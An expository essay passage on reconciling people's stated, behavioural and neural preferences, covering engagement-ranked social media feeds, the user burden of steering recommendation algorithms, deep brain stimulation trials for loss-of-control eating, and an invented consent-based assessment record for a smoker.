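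Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) reported a preregistered audit of Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with the posts those users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said such posts made them feel worse. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

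In an earlier version of the paper, for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Milli and colleagues also examined ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but might also reinforce echo chambers. One plausible reason is that people who say they don't want insults from their opponents may not want their opponents' reasonable posts either. If so, a feed could follow a user's stated wishes and still give her a narrower view of politics than she would endorse if she noticed it.

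### Combining the two signals

If neither behaviour nor stated preferences are good enough alone, a designer may want to use both. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is no solution, because people often know which option they like without knowing why. It suggests that algorithms should predict more things, including stated preferences, the sentiment of the content and how fast users interact with it.

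Recent work has improved on ranking by engagement alone but has not quite tested this idea. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the researchers chose what to demote, so the result does not show that the feed followed each user's own ideals.

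Behaviour also gives more than one signal. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of X, formerly Twitter, that traced the feed's poor fit with users' values to tensions between different types of engagement. An angry reply and a bookmark both count as engagement, but they provide different evidence of what someone values. The program in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment likewise used both people's inclination to read an article at once and their inclination to save it.

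A designer who combines the signals in a weighted average will again hide the conflict between them. Suppose a feed can show a reader one of three articles, with these invented scores out of ten.

| Article | Actual preference | Ideal preference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity scandal | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Pension guide | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Science story | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging actual and ideal preferences selects the science story, which is a sensible compromise. On a day without a science story, though, the scandal is selected if actual preferences get even slightly more weight, and the pension guide if ideal ones do. If most days are like this, the reader will see almost nothing but scandals or almost nothing but pension guides, depending on a decision the designer may have made without much thought.

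It is safer to predict the two preferences separately, look first for articles that score reasonably well on both, and let the reader decide how to divide the remaining places. Khambatta and colleagues suggest a control like this, which would let people ask for more on retirement savings and less celebrity gossip even if they click more on the gossip.

### What it costs a user to steer a feed

Without such a control, a user can influence an engagement-based feed only through what she engages with. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses what this requires of her, using a model that extends the two-system account of Kleinberg and colleagues. In the model, the user's reflective system 2 determines whether she engages with an item, and her impulsive system 1 then determines for how long. The algorithm estimates what type of user she is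 from whether she engages, and recommends whatever it predicts will hold her longest.

Suppose there are two types of item. Tempting items hold her for an average time of L(a), and worthwhile items for a shorter time, L(b), although she gets more from them. If she engages with everything, the algorithm has no reason to recommend worthwhile items. To change that, she has to engage with tempting items with a probability f low enough that

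f < L(b) / L(a).

If she spends ten minutes on each tempting item and four on each worthwhile one, she must refuse more than 60% of the tempting items. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment and for the moment has nothing better to view.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how patient she has to be. Say a tempting item is worth 1 to her and a worthwhile item is worth 3, and the algorithm takes ten recommendations to recognise what she wants. During those ten, her refusals cost her about 0.6 per recommendation. Afterwards she gains 2 each time. If she values each recommendation at a fraction γ of the one before it, the effort pays off only if

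0.6 × (1 − γ¹⁰) < 2 × γ¹⁰,

which requires γ to be above about 0.86. If the algorithm takes twenty recommendations to recognise her, γ has to be above 0.93. It may well take longer when many other users really do prefer the tempting items, because their behaviour shapes what the algorithm shows by default.

Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest horizon over which a user must plan for steering to be worthwhile. A user who plans less far ahead ends up serving the algorithm's objective rather than partly steering it toward her own. This is unfortunate for people in conflict, because those who find it hardest to give up something now for a later benefit are the least able to improve their feeds.

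A small signal that takes some effort can greatly reduce the burden. Shirali's example is a button that only signals that the user's reflective side is not interested. In the simplified version, suppose she views the tempting items but presses the button each time, with an effort of 0.1 per press, and the algorithm gives ten presses the same weight as ten spells of refusing. She then needs a γ of only about 0.74. This result depends on the algorithm responding that way, and a company that cares only about viewing time has little reason to act on the button unless it expects people who press it to leave.

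The model is theoretical and assumes an algorithm that already responds as well as possible to users' strategies. It also assumes that a user's interests stay fixed within a session but can change between sessions. For example, someone might want calm music while working and find her favourite singer distracting, but want to hear that singer in the evening.

Acting strategically also makes a person's values harder to estimate from their behaviour. A user who skips videos she enjoys, in order to train her feed, will look as if she doesn't enjoy them. Shirali cites two studies with evidence that people act strategically towards algorithms. If the platform asked the user what she wanted, or gave her a working button to say so, she wouldn't need to pretend, and her behaviour would be easier to interpret.

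### Brain stimulation by prior consent

An experimental treatment for loss-of-control eating, in which people feel unable to stop eating, involves self-report, behaviour and brain activity. *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating* (Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues, 2022) reports on two women who received it, aged 45 and 56, with binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Both had regained most or all of the weight they lost after gastric bypass surgery, and had tried diets, exercise, support groups and medication. Surgeons placed electrodes in each woman's nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and connected them to a device in the skull that can record brain activity and deliver stimulation.

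For six months the device only recorded. In the laboratory, the researchers put each woman in a low mood, which often sets off a binge, and served her a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favourite foods. Slow electrical activity (2 to 8 cycles a second) rose in the left accumbens in the two seconds before a bite when she felt out of control, but not when she ate an ordinary meal. At home, the women swiped a magnet over the device whenever they had a craving and were about to eat, and noted how strong the craving was. The slow activity was generally higher at these times than when they were relaxed or merely hungry.

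The team then programmed the device to deliver ten seconds of stimulation whenever it detected this activity on both sides of the brain. After six months, episodes of uncontrolled eating had fallen by 80% in one woman and 87% in the other. They had lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms, and the second woman no longer met the criteria for binge eating disorder. Neither had a serious side effect.

These results are encouraging, but the study was very small. For most of that time the women knew they were receiving stimulation, there was no comparison group, and the women reported the episode counts themselves. Freethink's *Electrically stimulating the brain helps stop binge eating* cites an estimate that the treatment would need a trial of at least 100 people before US regulators could approve it.

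The signal is also an imprecise marker of craving. The device detected it and stimulated about 400 times a day, but before treatment the women had lost control of their eating only four or five times a week. Most of the stimulation must therefore have come when no binge was about to happen, and Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal was not always specific to craving.

In a third patient, the signal looked more like a sign of vulnerability than of craving itself. *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (Choi, Nho and colleagues, 2025) describes a 60-year-old woman who had the same implant but had not yet received any stimulation. She was taking tirzepatide, a diabetes drug that also reduces appetite. In the second to fourth months after surgery she reported only five episodes of severe preoccupation with food, and her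 slow brain activity during them was no higher than when she was relaxed. In the next three months the signal appeared, some weeks before her cravings were at their worst. She reported eleven episodes in that period, seven of them in the last month. With one patient and no control, recovery from surgery or some other change could explain the pattern.

None of this makes the treatment improper, because the signal only sets its timing, and each woman had already sought treatment and given informed consent. The first two women received no payment, and ethics boards and the US Food and Drug Administration oversaw the trial. The third had said that she kept ordering meals and snacking despite wanting to resist, and that she felt guilty afterwards. These facts are good evidence that the consent came from a considered wish rather than a passing one.

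Approval after treatment needs more careful interpretation, because a better mood might make a person more content with almost any treatment. The team had begun stimulation at electrode contacts that lifted the patients' mood in testing. One participant, Robyn Baldwin, sounded as if she had got what she wanted when she told the *New York Times*, according to Freethink, "I'm no longer a craving person". It would be sensible to ask patients about the device both when it is on and after it has been off for a while.

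The same procedure would be harder to justify for a patient who identifies with her anorexia. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which proposes ethical standards for such research, recommends an independent assessment of the patient's competence to consent, then a detailed discussion of her motives, hopes and expectations. A patient may understand every fact about the operation and still be unable to choose recovery, or may choose it and be unable to act on that choice.

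Prior consent should also cover what happens if the person changes her mind. If Ana asks the app to block her evening orders and then demands a packet at ten o'clock, she might be withdrawing her consent, or this might be exactly the kind of order she wanted blocked. She can settle this in advance, for example by agreeing that a request to lift the block takes effect the next morning. If she still wants it lifted then, the app should lift it.

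### A record for Ana

The record below shows how an assessor could document all this for Ana. Every entry is invented. The three scores are averages over four separate days, and the assessor estimated the errors from how much each score varied between days.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 October 2026 |
| Scores for smoking, with standard errors | Self-report −2 (±1), behaviour +2 (±1), brain measure +1.5 (±1) |
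| Check against noise | A single value would produce scores this far apart about 4% of the time |
| Embarrassment | Unlikely: she chose nicotine patches over $30 in cash and staked $50 of her own money on quitting |
| Accepting any offer | Unlikely: she refused a contract to watch more television and one to watch less |
| Missing information | Unlikely: she knew the risks of her brand, and a leaflet changed nothing |
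| Setting, change of mind, or a general attitude | Partly: of 20 cigarettes she answered questions about at the time, she tried to resist 13, all at home, and approved of the 7 she smoked with colleagues |
| Her own account | "At home it's just a habit I hate. At work it's the only time I talk to anyone." |
| Side favoured | At home, her objection, with a probability of 0.7. At work, neither |
| Action | With her consent, the app delays evening orders until morning and offers patches. It does nothing about smoking at work |
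| How she can stop it | She can cancel at any time, and the change takes effect the next morning |
| Ask again | 2 November 2026, once in the morning and once in the evening. The delay ends that day unless she renews it |

The brain measure adds little here. Without it, a test of the difference between self-report and behaviour gives a p-value of 0.03, so the assessor could have found the conflict without a scanner. The questions about individual cigarettes were much more useful, because they showed that Ana objects to some of her cigarettes and values the company that comes with others, rather than being in conflict about smoking in general. A single score for smoking would have missed this, even if it had preserved the disagreement between the measures.

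A 0.7 probability that Ana's objection reflects what she really wants is enough to justify some actions but not others. Suppose leaving her without help would do 3 units of harm if the objection does reflect what she wants. If it doesn't, delaying her orders overnight would do 1 unit of harm, and blocking them permanently would do 9. By the rule for weighing the two mistakes, the delay is justified if the probability is above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the permanent block only if it is above 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75. The assessor can therefore offer the delay now and hold off on the permanent block unless Ana asks for it.
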